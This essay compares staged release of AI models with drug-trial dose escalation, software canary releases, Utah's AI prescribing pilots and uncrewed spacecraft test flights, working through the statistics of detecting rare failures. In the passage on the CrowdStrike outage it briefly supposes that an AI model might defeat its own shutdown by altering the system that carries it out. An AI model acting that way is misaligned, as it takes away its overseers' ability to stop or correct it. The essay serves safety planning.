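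Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, r. It is 0 if one session's result gives no information about another session by the same user, and 1 if all of a user's sessions succeed or fail together. Suppose each user has m sessions, and call the variance of a single session's result v. If the sessions were independent, the variance of a user's total would be mv. Correlation adds rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of sessions, which brings the variance to mv × [1 + (m − 1)r]. The estimated failure rate is then only as precise as it would be with a smaller number of independent sessions:

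effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If 30 users run 100 sessions each, and sessions from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 3,000 sessions then count as about 275 independent ones. If none of the 3,000 fails, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1.1% on the failure rate, compared with 0.1% if all the sessions were independent.

Suppose the model fails in a tenth of sessions for one user in ten, because of how they work, and never fails for anyone else. The overall failure rate is 1%, and the correlation between sessions by the same user is about 0.09. The chance that 30 randomly chosen users include none of the affected users is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. When that happens, the developer sees no failures, however many sessions those 30 people complete.

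More users therefore help much more than extra sessions from the same users:

| Users | Sessions each | Total sessions | Effective number, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 275 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 297 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,579 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

With 30 users and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number can never exceed 30/0.1, or 300.

The formula is exact for the precision of an average, but only approximate when a developer combines it with the rule of three. The approximation tends to be conservative, because other patterns of failure with the same correlation can leave less room for hidden problems. Nobody can measure the correlation of a failure that has not yet happened, which is a harder problem. A developer could estimate it from milder, more common failures, such as abandoned tasks, and then repeat the calculation with a higher value.

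Users can also resemble one another. Thirty employees of the same company may share software, training and habits, in which case they count as fewer than 30 independent users. Identical agents are an extreme case. If a developer gives 1,000 copies of an agent the same instructions and files, the correlation may be close to 1, and running all of them may be worth little more than running a few.

### How long to wait

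Drug researchers can base the interval partly on how long a compound stays in the body, but they also have to allow for the time laboratory tests take. The Royal Statistical Society working party wanted each trial plan to state the delay between taking a sample and receiving any result that bears on safety, because a shorter interval would end before the result arrived.

An AI model has no half-life from which to calculate a waiting time, so the wait has to be long enough for someone to detect the model's mistakes. Someone may notice within minutes that the model deleted the wrong file, but a security flaw in code it wrote may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it months later.

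Suppose 5% of users will eventually suffer some harm, and that half of the still-hidden harms appear every 30 days. After seven days, 1 − 2^(−7/30), or about 15%, will have appeared. With 100 independent users, the chance of seeing at least one case by then is 53%. After 60 days, 75% of the harms will have appeared and the chance of seeing at least one rises to 98%. Watching 100 users for seven days is about as informative as watching 15 users until every harm has appeared. If all 100 seem fine after a week, the eventual harm rate could still be as high as 20%.

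Waiting for every late harm would stop almost any release. The European guideline partly addresses this for drugs by having researchers continue to follow earlier cohorts and review their data cumulatively. If the plan requires 48 hours of safety data before the next dose and someone falls ill on day seven, that illness still counts in later decisions. However, *BE-BOIN*, which presents a trial design for late-appearing harms, notes that decisions made before all results are in are less certain, and that the uncertainty grows with the number of people whose results are pending.

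An AI developer could likewise admit a second group after a week without quick failures, keep watching the first group for three months, and give only partial weight to users with incomplete follow-up. It can also shorten the delay by checking more closely for problems. If reviewers inspect all the model's code within a day of its being written, the developer doesn't have to wait for an attacker to find the flaws the reviewers catch.

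### When the first users are unlike the later ones

Researchers often choose a sentinel who is likely to cope well. *Recombinant fragment of human surfactant protein D* describes a trial of a lung treatment for premature babies. The first baby must have been born after more than 26 weeks of pregnancy, but babies born at 23 weeks may join later. Staff must wait 72 hours after the first baby's third dose before recruiting another. Starting with a more mature baby is kinder, but it gives weaker evidence about how the most fragile babies will respond.

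AI developers have the same problem when they begin with their own staff or vetted customers. These people know the model's weaknesses, write clear instructions and check its work, and they are unlikely to misuse it deliberately. This reduces the harm from early failures, but it also makes failures rarer than they will be among the public.

Suppose the model fails in 0.1% of sessions with trained staff and in 2% of sessions with ordinary customers. In 275 independent staff sessions, there is a 76% chance of no failures. If the developer takes this as a sign that customers will be equally safe and releases the model, the next 1,000 customer sessions will include 20 failures on average. A larger staff trial would measure the failure rate more precisely, but only for staff.

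One remedy is to use two sets of sentinels. Trusted users go first, since they are the most likely to spot a serious fault and stop. The developer then picks a second set from the people it plans to admit next and gives them few permissions at the start. It picks them at random because people who volunteer for early access tend to be enthusiasts. The second set needs 59 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 5% of future customers, since the chance of missing that group is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

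## Raising exposure step by step

If the sentinel stays healthy and the first cohort has no problems, researchers have evidence about only one dose. They still have to decide how much to raise the dose for the next cohort, and they write most of the rules for that decision before anyone takes the drug.

### From single doses to repeated ones

Single doses come first partly because they show how fast the drug leaves the body, which researchers need to know before they plan repeated doses. Suppose half of a quickly absorbed drug leaves the body every 24 hours, and a volunteer takes the same dose each day. Half of the first dose remains when the volunteer takes the second, so the peak level rises to 1.5 times that of a single dose, then to 1.75 times, and levels off at twice. In general, with a half-life of t and a dose every τ hours, the peak levels off at

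1 / (1 − 2^(−τ/t))

times the single-dose peak. A drug with a 72-hour half-life, taken daily, builds up to about 4.8 times the single-dose peak.

The European rule that single doses should already have reached these blood levels therefore limits the repeated dose. If volunteers have tolerated single doses of up to 100 mg, the daily dose can be at most 50 mg for the 24-hour drug and about 20 mg for the 72-hour one. The European Medicines Agency allows one exception. Researchers may exceed this limit if people taking repeated doses become tolerant to side effects that single doses caused, provided the plan included this option and exposure stays below its preset maximum. The plan must also state the longest time any cohort will take the drug.

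### The size and timing of a step

A company's trial plan must state the largest multiple by which the dose or exposure may rise from one cohort to the next, and the largest number of cohorts. The European Medicines Agency wants the size of each step to reflect how steeply the drug's effects rise with dose, how sure the researchers are of that relationship, and how reliably they could spot a side effect before it became serious. Researchers should consider smaller steps if the drug's level in the blood rises faster than the dose, particularly towards the end of the trial. Schultz-Heienbrok and colleagues add that once a dose is biologically active, anything more than a doubling needs thorough justification.

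How much a dose increase raises a drug's effect depends on how steep the dose-response curve is. A standard formula is E = Dʰ / (Dʰ + Mʰ), where E is the effect as a share of the maximum, D is the dose, M is the dose that produces half the maximum effect, and h describes the curve's steepness. Rearranging gives E/(1 − E) = (D/M)ʰ, so doubling the dose multiplies E/(1 − E) by 2ʰ. If the current dose produces 10% of the maximum effect, doubling it raises the effect to 18% when h is 1 and to 64% when h is 4. When h is 4, a 19% dose increase is enough to reach 18%.

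Researchers may not dose a new cohort until they have treated the previous one and reviewed its data. They can sometimes proceed without complete measurements of the drug's blood levels or intended effects, but never without the safety data. The trial plan also fixes the time between cohorts. It can allow a longer review if odd results appear, but the European Medicines Agency requires a substantial amendment, a formal change that needs approval, before a company shortens any review. This requirement is useful when a trial is late and its managers want to catch up.

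Schultz-Heienbrok and colleagues describe a German approach called the guardrail concept, in which the approved plan sets limits on exposure and rules for each decision. Researchers who stay within those limits can move to the next part of the trial without a new application.

### The 3+3 rule

Cancer trials traditionally use a simple procedure to find the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose whose side effects doctors consider acceptable. The trial plan defines which side effects are bad enough to count against a dose. The researchers then follow these steps:

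1. Three patients take the dose.
2. If none has such a side effect, three new patients take the next higher dose.
3. If one has a side effect, three more patients take the same dose. The researchers raise the dose only if none of these three has one.
4. If two or more patients at the same dose have a side effect, the dose is too high. The researchers stop escalating and usually choose the dose below it, often after checking it in six patients.

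If each patient independently has probability p of a side effect, the chance of raising the dose is (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵. The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a side effect. The second is the chance that exactly one of them does and none of the three extra patients does. The total is about 91% when p is 10%, 49% when it is 30% and 17% when it is 50%.

Small errors add up over several doses. The table shows a five-dose trial in which the researchers want to find the dose that harms 30% of patients.

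| Dose | True rate of side effects | Chance of passing this dose | Chance that the trial chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 97% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 91% | 26% |
| 3 | 20% | 71% | 32% |
| 4 | 30% | 49% | 26% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% | 5% |

The trial finds the right dose about a quarter of the time. In 69% of cases it ends with a lower dose or, rarely, with none. The 3+3 rule is cautious in that sense, but a low dose is not necessarily better for a patient with cancer, who may get the side effects without much benefit.

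### Designs that aim at a target

The 3+3 rule has no target rate of side effects, so researchers who would accept side effects in 20% of patients follow the same steps as researchers who would accept them in 35%. They also base each decision on at most six patients, even if the trial could enroll more.

In 2015 the statisticians Suyu Liu and Ying Yuan published an alternative called the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN. Researchers first choose a target rate of serious side effects, such as 30%, a rate that is clearly too low, and one that is clearly too high. By default the low and high rates are 0.6 and 1.4 times the target, here 18% and 42%. After each cohort, the researchers calculate the share of all patients treated at the current dose who had a serious side effect, and compare it with two boundaries.

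The lower boundary is the observed share that fits a true rate of 18% exactly as well as it fits 30%. If a share x of n patients has a side effect, the probability of that result is proportional to p^(xn) × (1 − p)^((1 − x)n). Setting this equal for p = 0.18 and p = 0.30 and taking logarithms gives

x = ln(0.82/0.70) / ln[(0.30 × 0.82)/(0.18 × 0.70)] ≈ 0.236

The same calculation for 30% and 42% gives an upper boundary of 0.359. At or below the lower boundary the researchers raise the dose, and at or above the upper one they reduce it. In between, they give the same dose to more patients. They can turn the boundaries into a table before the trial begins:

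| Patients treated at this dose | Raise the dose | Keep it | Lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 with side effects | 1 | 2 or more |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 12 | 0 to 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |

The two methods differ when two of six patients have side effects. The dose fails under the 3+3 rule, but under BOIN three more patients take it, because 33% is close to the target rate. BOIN also lets researchers go back up after reducing a dose, which the 3+3 rule normally forbids. A separate safety rule removes a dose, and every dose above it, when there is a more than 95% probability that its true side-effect rate exceeds the target. This happens if all of the first three patients have side effects.

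The older continual reassessment method, which John O'Quigley and colleagues proposed in 1990, uses more of the data than BOIN. It fits a curve linking dose to harm across all the doses so far, updates the curve after each cohort, and gives the next patients the dose whose estimated rate of harm is closest to the target. It can be more accurate than simpler rules, but it requires a statistician to run the model during the trial, and a badly chosen curve can lead to poor dose choices. With BOIN, doctors can instead check a table by eye.

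### Cancer patients, healthy volunteers and AI users

A target of 30% makes sense only because many people in early cancer trials have run out of standard treatments and the drug might help them. Healthy volunteers can expect no medical benefit, and the European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to search for the maximum tolerated dose in them.

Most AI users are closer to healthy volunteers. They want the new model's help, but they can usually manage with the old one. Other people the model could harm, such as someone whose bank records it handles, never agreed to take part. A developer that keeps widening access until something goes badly wrong is looking for a maximum tolerated dose in the wrong population. It would do better to base the limit on benefit. If a coding model does useful work with a human check every hour, and letting it run unchecked all day adds little, there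 is no reason to try all-day runs on customers.

Some users do have more at stake. A security team in the middle of an attack may reasonably accept a tool that sometimes breaks things, and so may people who cannot get a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that up to 500,000 residents of the state lack adequate access to mental health care, and uses this to argue for letting AI renew psychiatric prescriptions. That is a fair argument for accepting more risk, as long as patients know about the risk and would otherwise get no care.

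BOIN's arithmetic can still be useful for AI if the failures are small and easy to reverse, though no target failure rate is acceptable for grave harms. Suppose a developer accepts that users will have to correct errors in 1% of tasks. With the same default multiples, the boundaries are 0.78% and 1.19%. In 10,000 tasks, the developer would widen access after 78 errors or fewer and cut it back after 119 or more. But if the tasks come from a few similar users and provide only as much information as 275 independent tasks, chance alone typically shifts the observed rate by about 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the distance between the boundaries.

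### Canary releases

Software companies raise exposure in steps through canary releases, named after the birds that miners carried to warn them of poisonous gas. Engineers send an update to a small share of machines, perhaps 1%, and compare crashes, errors and response times with those on machines still running the old version. If the numbers look normal, they send the update to 5%, then 25%, then all machines. If not, they restore the old version, often automatically.

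A canary release gives each machine the whole update, so it increases the size of the cohort but not the dose. Its two advantages over a drug trial are that the machines still running the old version always provide a comparison group, and that restoring a machine is usually much easier than getting a drug out of someone's body.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. Falcon works deep inside the operating system, so its failure crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed procedures. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days, and the insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies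 at $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike did stage new versions of Falcon itself, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it also sent out frequent files defining what Falcon should look for, and those went to everyone at once. The company relied on an automatic check, which had a bug, and on the success of earlier files of the same kind. This new kind of file could refer to 21 pieces of information, while Falcon supplied only 20. The files sent in March and April had ignored the 21st, so their success was poor evidence that the July file, the first to use it, would work.

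If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to one in a thousand of the machines it crashed, about 8,500 would have gone down. Even one test machine would have revealed the fault, because it crashed computers almost immediately. The usual argument for speed, that a delayed security update leaves customers exposed to attackers, may justify waiting an hour instead of a week before the full release, but it can't justify releasing to everyone at once.

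Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers either. Many crashed at every restart before they could download the correction, so staff had to fix them by hand. Similarly, switching off an AI model would not reverse changes it had already made to files or payments it had already sent, and the switch-off itself might not work if the model had altered the system that carries it out. CrowdStrike later introduced canary stages for these files and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

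### An AI prescriber in Utah

A pilot in Utah loosens human control in steps, which is closer to raising a dose. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began letting an AI write first prescriptions for acne under a one-year agreement with the state. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI handles only mild to moderate acne and prescribes only topical drugs, while a human clinician handles everything else. Adults answer a questionnaire, scan their faces with a phone, and then check in weekly. The company says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

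ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | None stated |

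To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits the company from changing its safety plan unless every party signs, similar to the European amendment rule. The company also may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm the AI causes.

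This is a real escalation scheme, with a set number of patients, a minimum wait, a threshold and outside sign-off at each step. But the two measures used as thresholds are weaker than they look. In the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient, so a lack of serious harm is evidence about the AI combined with two doctors, and only the agreement rate is evidence about the AI alone. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be as low as about 89%.

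Moving to the second stage also increases both the AI's independence and the number of patients it treats. If physicians disagreed with 5% of its prescriptions, about 25 of 500 patients would receive one that a physician would have written differently, and some would use it for a week before the review. That risk is modest for acne cream. Reviewers would catch fewer errors in the third stage. If five prescriptions in a month are wrong and cause no obvious side effect, a 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including any of them.

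Two older Utah pilots, in which AI only renews existing prescriptions, use other thresholds. For Legion Health, which handles psychiatric drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians review in advance. This allows at most four disagreements. On the next 1,000 requests, which physicians review afterwards, it requires more than 99%, or at most nine disagreements. The higher standard makes sense for the second group because an error is more likely to reach a patient when review comes afterwards.

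Doctronic's Utah pilot, in which an AI can renew about 190 common medicines, began in January 2026. According to Deseret News (2026), the AI cannot leave the first phase until it has renewed at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes, which it had not done by late April. The phase therefore cannot end before the least commonly renewed class reaches 250. This is a good rule because hundreds of correct renewals of blood pressure pills are little evidence that the AI will handle a thyroid drug correctly. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, counts the phased review among the pilot's meaningful safeguards in a commentary summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

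Whether Doctronic's AI would meet Nolla's threshold depends on how agreement is defined. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's early renewal decisions, and that the figure rose to 97% after a second physician's review. Only the higher figure would meet the threshold. A developer that chose the definition after seeing the results could therefore pick one that lets it pass.

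The company has reported no adverse events. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing data that Doctronic gave the state, says that physicians flagged 13 of the reviewed renewals for safety concerns and that both reviewers disagreed with the AI in those cases. From January to September the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the figures for the state.

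Physicians can also wrongly agree with the AI. Some medicines on the list require regular blood tests, and researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic found no public evidence that the system has access to the results. If the reviewing physician doesn't have them either, both may approve a renewal that they should refuse.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the Doctronic programme immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted the board. It warned that patients who renew medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Harm that slow would not show up in a stage lasting a few weeks. The state evidently took the complaint about consultation seriously, because KSL reports that board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

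### What to raise first

An AI developer can use the rule of three to roughly size its steps. If n independent users come to no harm in a stage long enough for any harm to appear, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of harm is about 3/n. If the next group is k times as large, the expected number of people harmed is therefore at most about 3/n × kn = 3k, whatever n is. That limit is about 30 people for a tenfold step and 6 for a doubling. Going from 100 users to a million takes four tenfold steps or 14 doublings, which at two weeks per step is 8 weeks or 28. Tenfold steps may be fine for a model that only answers questions about spreadsheets, but they are too large for one that can send money.

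Raising two settings together also makes problems harder to trace. If a developer gives a model access to email and doubles its unsupervised hours in the same week, and complaints then rise, the developer won't know which change caused them and will have to undo both or guess. The effects can also multiply, so the combined step may be much larger than it seems. Drug researchers follow a similar principle when they study how a meal changes a drug's absorption. They may run this study alongside the rising single doses, but the European Medicines Agency wants them to use an exposure no higher than one that an earlier cohort has already cleared. Test pilots also widen an aircraft's flight envelope (the range of conditions in which it may fly) a little at a time.

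Changing one setting at a time is slow. Five settings with three increases each would take 30 weeks at two weeks per increase, and the developer might have a better model by then. Testing settings separately would also miss failures that occur only when they are combined, such as a model that handles email well for an hour but loses track of its instructions after a day. The developer can save time by testing changes in parallel on separate groups. Over the same two weeks, one group gets email access, another gets longer unsupervised work, and a third keeps the old settings for comparison. If both changes go well, combining them is a separate step with its own small group.

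The best order depends on which harm worries the developer most. If the main worry is that the model will make damaging mistakes on its own, the number of users should rise first, while permissions stay low. More users will reveal more kinds of failure, and the low permissions will limit the damage from each. The developer can then let the model read files, then make changes that people can reverse. Longer unsupervised work should come later, because mistakes build up as a drug does with repeated doses. If a model leaves ten errors a week in a company's files and staff find and fix half of the errors there each week, the total levels off at about 20. If they fix only a fifth, it levels off at about 50. Actions that nobody can undo should come last.

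If the main worry is deliberate misuse, the order is nearly reversed. A small vetted group can try broad permissions early. Anonymous users get access late, and the safeguards stay on for them.

A frontier model usually raises both worries, so its developer needs two tracks. One gives a few trusted organisations more permissions step by step, and the other gives a version with few permissions to a growing number of ordinary users. Success on both tracks is not evidence that a million ordinary users can safely have every tool the trusted organisations had. The developer should open one tool at a time to a small random sample of ordinary users, starting with tools whose actions users can reverse.

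## What uncrewed test flights reveal before a crew flies

A developer can enable an AI model's tools one at a time, but a new spacecraft's first full test is a complete mission without a crew. If that flight fails, the builder loses a vehicle and perhaps a year. The builder learns a good deal from a successful flight, but one success doesn't rule out faults that appear only on some flights.

### What human rating requires

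Some of the best evidence on how many uncrewed test flights to make comes from Constellation, a programme that never flew a crew. NASA set it up in 2005 to replace the Space Shuttle and return to the Moon, and the president proposed cancelling it in 2010. Noriega, Arceneaux and colleagues, who had worked in its programme office, look back on it in *First Crewed Flight* (2011).

NASA's human-rating rules at the time set three requirements that applied from the first design work to the vehicle's disposal. The whole system had to be able to carry out its missions safely with people aboard. Its design had to let people work with it in ways that improved safety. The system also had to include ways of recovering the crew from danger, such as an escape system.

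None of this established when managers should put the first crew aboard. NASA's engineering and safety centre offered a general criterion, which was to fly people once the benefit is worth the remaining risk. Noriega and colleagues object that managers can interpret this very broadly. If nobody has established that a particular test is essential, managers can easily cut it when money runs short. The criterion also weighs only identified risks, so it leaves out unknown unknowns, the causes of failure that nobody had thought of before running the system.

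### Testing beyond the specification

Engineers spend much of their effort on verification, which means checking a vehicle against its written specification. If the specification requires a valve to open within a tenth of a second, they time the valve. A good specification draws on decades of earlier failures, but it cannot cover a problem its writers never encountered. Noriega and colleagues think the aerospace industry has become fixated on verification.

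An important principle in flight testing is "test like you fly", which means running the real hardware and software, assembled as they will be for the mission, through realistic operations in realistic conditions. This can reveal that parts which passed their own tests interfere with one another. It can also reveal problems that people have forgotten. During the countdown for Constellation's first test rocket, engineers rediscovered that a vehicle can build up static electricity in flight, a problem that had troubled the Shuttle several years earlier.

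To protect such tests, Noriega and colleagues recommend starting a programme with an "incompressible" list of the tests that managers must have before deciding to fly a crew, whatever happens to the budget. They acknowledge that designers know least about the vehicle at that stage, so the list rests on judgement and someone determined to cut the budget can still challenge it. Constellation had not finished its list by its preliminary design review because managers had concentrated on requirements and design problems.

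### How quickly new rockets improve

Noriega and colleagues also tabulate the early launches of uncrewed rockets by experienced developers since 1980. They include only failures during the climb that would have killed a crew or forced it to abort. Counting their entries gives these rates:

| Launch of a new rocket | Launches | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 | 14 | 25% |
| Second | 56 | 12 | 21% |
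| Third | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Fourth | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| Fifth | 44 | 3 | 7% |

The rate falls most sharply at the third launch and levels off at around the seventh. Noriega and colleagues conclude that one test flight removes much less risk than two or three. They attribute the improvement mainly to developers finding problems they had not anticipated and fixing them before the next flight.

Part of the apparent fall in the failure rate could arise because a rocket that fails early may never fly again. But the rate also fell among the 44 rockets that reached a fifth launch. Excluding launches before 1980, it was 21% on their first launch (9 of 42) and 9% on their third (4 of 43). These figures overstate the danger to a crew, because a good escape system would save some of the people aboard a failing rocket.

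Extra uncrewed flights reduce the chance that a hidden fault first appears with a crew aboard. Suppose a fault appears on a fraction q of flights, and engineers correct it as soon as they see it. The chance that it first appears on the crewed flight, after k uncrewed ones, is q(1 − q)ᵏ. If the fault appears on every flight, one uncrewed test is enough. If it appears on one flight in four, the chance that it first appears on the crewed flight is 25% with no test flights, 19% after one, 14% after two and 11% after three.

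### How Constellation lost its test flights

Constellation's first vehicle was to be a capsule, Orion, on top of a new rocket, Ares I. The plan began with abort tests and two partial test flights of the rocket, called Ares I-X and Ares I-Y. Next came Orion-1, a complete flight with nobody aboard, and then Orion-2 with two astronauts. NASA cut the programme's budget every year, and managers removed tests to match:

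- After the first year they dropped a cargo version of Orion, and with it an uncrewed flight that would have docked automatically with the space station.
- They then deleted a separate high-altitude abort test and moved its objectives to Ares I-Y.
- In late 2009 they cancelled Ares I-Y, so the high-altitude abort test disappeared as well.

Ares I-X flew in October 2009, but with a dummy upper stage and a shorter booster left over from the Shuttle, so the complete rocket would have flown only once before carrying people. Constellation's goal was a risk of losing the crew of around 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the estimate for the Shuttle.

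Each cut looked reasonable by itself, because managers could drop a test if they found room for its objectives in a later one, and the decision on when to fly a crew was always some years away. But later results may arrive after the design is settled, and fewer flights give a hidden fault fewer chances to appear. The managers were easing an obvious budget problem by taking on a risk that nobody could measure. By the end, they could not agree on which flight should carry the first crew.

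### Why the first Shuttle carried a crew

The Space Shuttle had no uncrewed orbital test before two astronauts flew it on its first launch in April 1981. NASA did not know exactly how the winged craft would handle during re-entry, and it would be out of radio contact for part of the descent. Pilots could respond to surprises that ground controllers could not see or correct, and might save a valuable reusable vehicle.

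This was a real benefit, but NASA greatly underestimated the risk to the crew. It had assumed a chance of losing them of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. In 2011, its Shuttle safety office put the first flight's risk at 1 in 9. Noriega and colleagues blame optimistic judgement about known hazards and too little allowance for unknown ones. One unknown hazard appeared at ignition, when a pressure wave from the boosters was much stronger than engineers had predicted and buckled struts that supported a propellant tank.

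If managers had believed the risk was 1 in 9, they would have had a strong reason to spend more on automatic landing. The Soviet Union later showed that this was possible when its shuttle, Buran, flew to orbit and back with nobody aboard in 1988. Constellation's managers could not use the Shuttle as a precedent anyway, because they had identified no task on the first flight that needed a pilot, and the only benefit they had established for carrying a crew was starting regular service earlier.

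### Starliner's early warnings

In 2014 NASA hired two companies to take astronauts to the International Space Station, so it would still have one vehicle if the other was delayed or grounded. Boeing received $4.2 billion for Starliner and SpaceX $2.6 billion for Crew Dragon, according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

Starliner has a capsule for the crew and a service module with most of the propulsion system. Small thrusters on the service module steer the craft by burning fuel with an oxidiser, and pressurised helium pushes these liquids through the pipes. Accounts in NASASpaceflight (2026), SpaceQ (2026) and The Space Review's *We failed them* show repeated trouble with this system:

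| Date | People aboard | Propulsion problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first flight | None (ground tests) | Signs that thrusters might run hotter than their qualification limits | The flight went ahead |
| December 2019 | None | Ten thrusters failed | Boeing prepared a second uncrewed flight |
| August 2021 | None (countdown test) | 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut | Boeing replaced the service module |
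| May 2022 | None | Three thrusters failed | NASA accepted the risk for a crewed flight |
| June 2024 | Two astronauts | Five thrusters failed and seven of eight helium manifolds leaked | The capsule returned empty |

The first flight went wrong because Starliner's clock was set incorrectly. The guidance software missed the time for an engine firing, and the thrusters fired so often that the craft used too much propellant to reach the station. NASA and Boeing's joint review also examined a second coding error and a loss of radio contact. Boeing had tested the software in separate pieces and ended its launch simulation when the capsule separated from the rocket. A longer simulation would have exposed the clock error before the flight.

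The 2022 flight docked with the station and landed safely, despite the three failed thrusters. On June 5, 2024, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off on a crewed test flight planned to last 8 to 14 days.

As Starliner approached the station, five thrusters shut down. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) explains that the software disabled them because the pressure in their combustion chambers had gone outside its limits. Heat had turned some of the oxidiser to vapour before it reached the chambers, and poorly held seals in the valves had swollen and restricted the flow. For a time Starliner could not move forward towards the station, and the crew had less control over which way it pointed. Controllers recovered four of the five thrusters, and the craft docked. The investigators later approved of the decision to dock, because backing away to try again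 could have made the thrusters worse.

In September 2024, NASA brought Starliner home without its crew after 93 days in space, in effect turning the second half of a crewed test into an uncrewed one. During the descent, a thruster on the capsule failed, leaving one backup for that direction of movement. The Space Review quotes the investigators' finding that losing the backup "would have resulted in a loss of crew". The backup kept working and the capsule landed safely, so a crew would have survived. Its crew, Wilmore and Williams, returned on a Crew Dragon in March 2025, after 286 days in space.

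### Why the warnings did not stop the programme

In February 2026, 20 months after the launch, NASA released its investigators' report and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. A flight can qualify through costs of more than $2 million or an unexpected loss of control, and this one cost about $200 million. Members of NASA's safety advisory panel argued that declaring a mishap or close call while Starliner was still docked would have made it much clearer who should decide how to bring the crew home.

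According to Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, the investigations after the uncrewed flights often stopped at the immediate cause of a failure or accepted the failure as unexplained. The immediate cause was easy to find in 2019, because the clock was wrong and made the thrusters fire too much. But three more thrusters failed in 2022 while the clock was working, so overuse from a software error could not explain all the failures.

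Engineers also had little to examine, because the failed thrusters were on the service module, which burns up in the atmosphere after the capsule separates. One lesson in the 2026 report is that Starliner should record data more often, which would make faults easier to detect and trace. An uncrewed flight is much less useful when the failed hardware is lost and the recorded data isn't detailed enough to make up for it.

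NASA then accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without determining whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. The investigators attributed this partly to the agency's "hands-off" approach to the contract, which left it knowing too little about the vehicle. They also found that Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and that NASA had accepted more risk because it wanted two successful providers.

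Launch schedules made matters worse. For 41 months of one five-year period before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date. Staff who keep expecting to fly soon have little time for an investigation that might take a year, and good reason to accept a quick repair.

More uncrewed flights might therefore have made little difference. Starliner's two test flights had already shown that its thrusters failed in space, and the programme needed a rule requiring engineers to explain each failure before astronauts flew. Isaacman has now promised something close to that, saying NASA will not put another crew aboard until it understands the technical causes, has fully qualified the propulsion system, and has carried out the appropriate recommendations.

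### Starliner's return to uncrewed testing

Starliner's next flight, Starliner-1, was originally planned as the first routine crewed mission but will carry only cargo. In September 2026 NASA and Boeing planned to launch it in December or January, and by late October they were aiming for January 2027. Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) reports that controllers will thoroughly exercise the thrusters on the way to the station. If that goes well, a crew could follow in mid-2028, although a statement quoted in Wall's *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028* (2026) describes NASA as "uncertain" about when human-rating certification will come.

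Boeing has added thermal barriers and parts that carry heat away from the thrusters, along with software that fires the thrusters less often. In ground tests, these changes lowered thruster temperatures by about 100°F (56°C). Boeing has also changed the material and size of the helium seals.

The service module's thruster valves were part of the fault, but Starliner-1 will not test their replacements. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports that the companies will complete the new valve design only after that uncrewed flight. Boeing intends to test the new valves extensively on the ground, and Starliner-1 should at least measure the heat they have to withstand. Under the current plan, though, their first test in space would be the 2028 flight, with a crew aboard.

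### Crew Dragon's hidden fault

SpaceX's Crew Dragon flew to the International Space Station and back without a crew in March 2019, and the flight went well. Six weeks later, the same capsule exploded on a test stand as engineers prepared to fire its escape engines. Oxidiser had leaked into the helium pipes, and when the system came up to pressure, the liquid struck a titanium valve and ignited it. A normal mission never uses the escape engines, so a successful flight is poor evidence that they are safe.

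SpaceX replaced the valves with seals that burst open only when the system pressurises. In January 2020 it launched another empty capsule and triggered the escape system during the climb. Boeing had tested Starliner's escape system from the ground and relied on analysis for the rest. Crew Dragon carried its first astronauts in May 2020 and now flies people routinely.

SpaceX also had more flight experience. An earlier Dragon had carried cargo to the station since 2012, and NASA required the company to fly the final version of its Falcon 9 rocket seven times before launching a crew. The historical failure curve levels off at the same number of flights.

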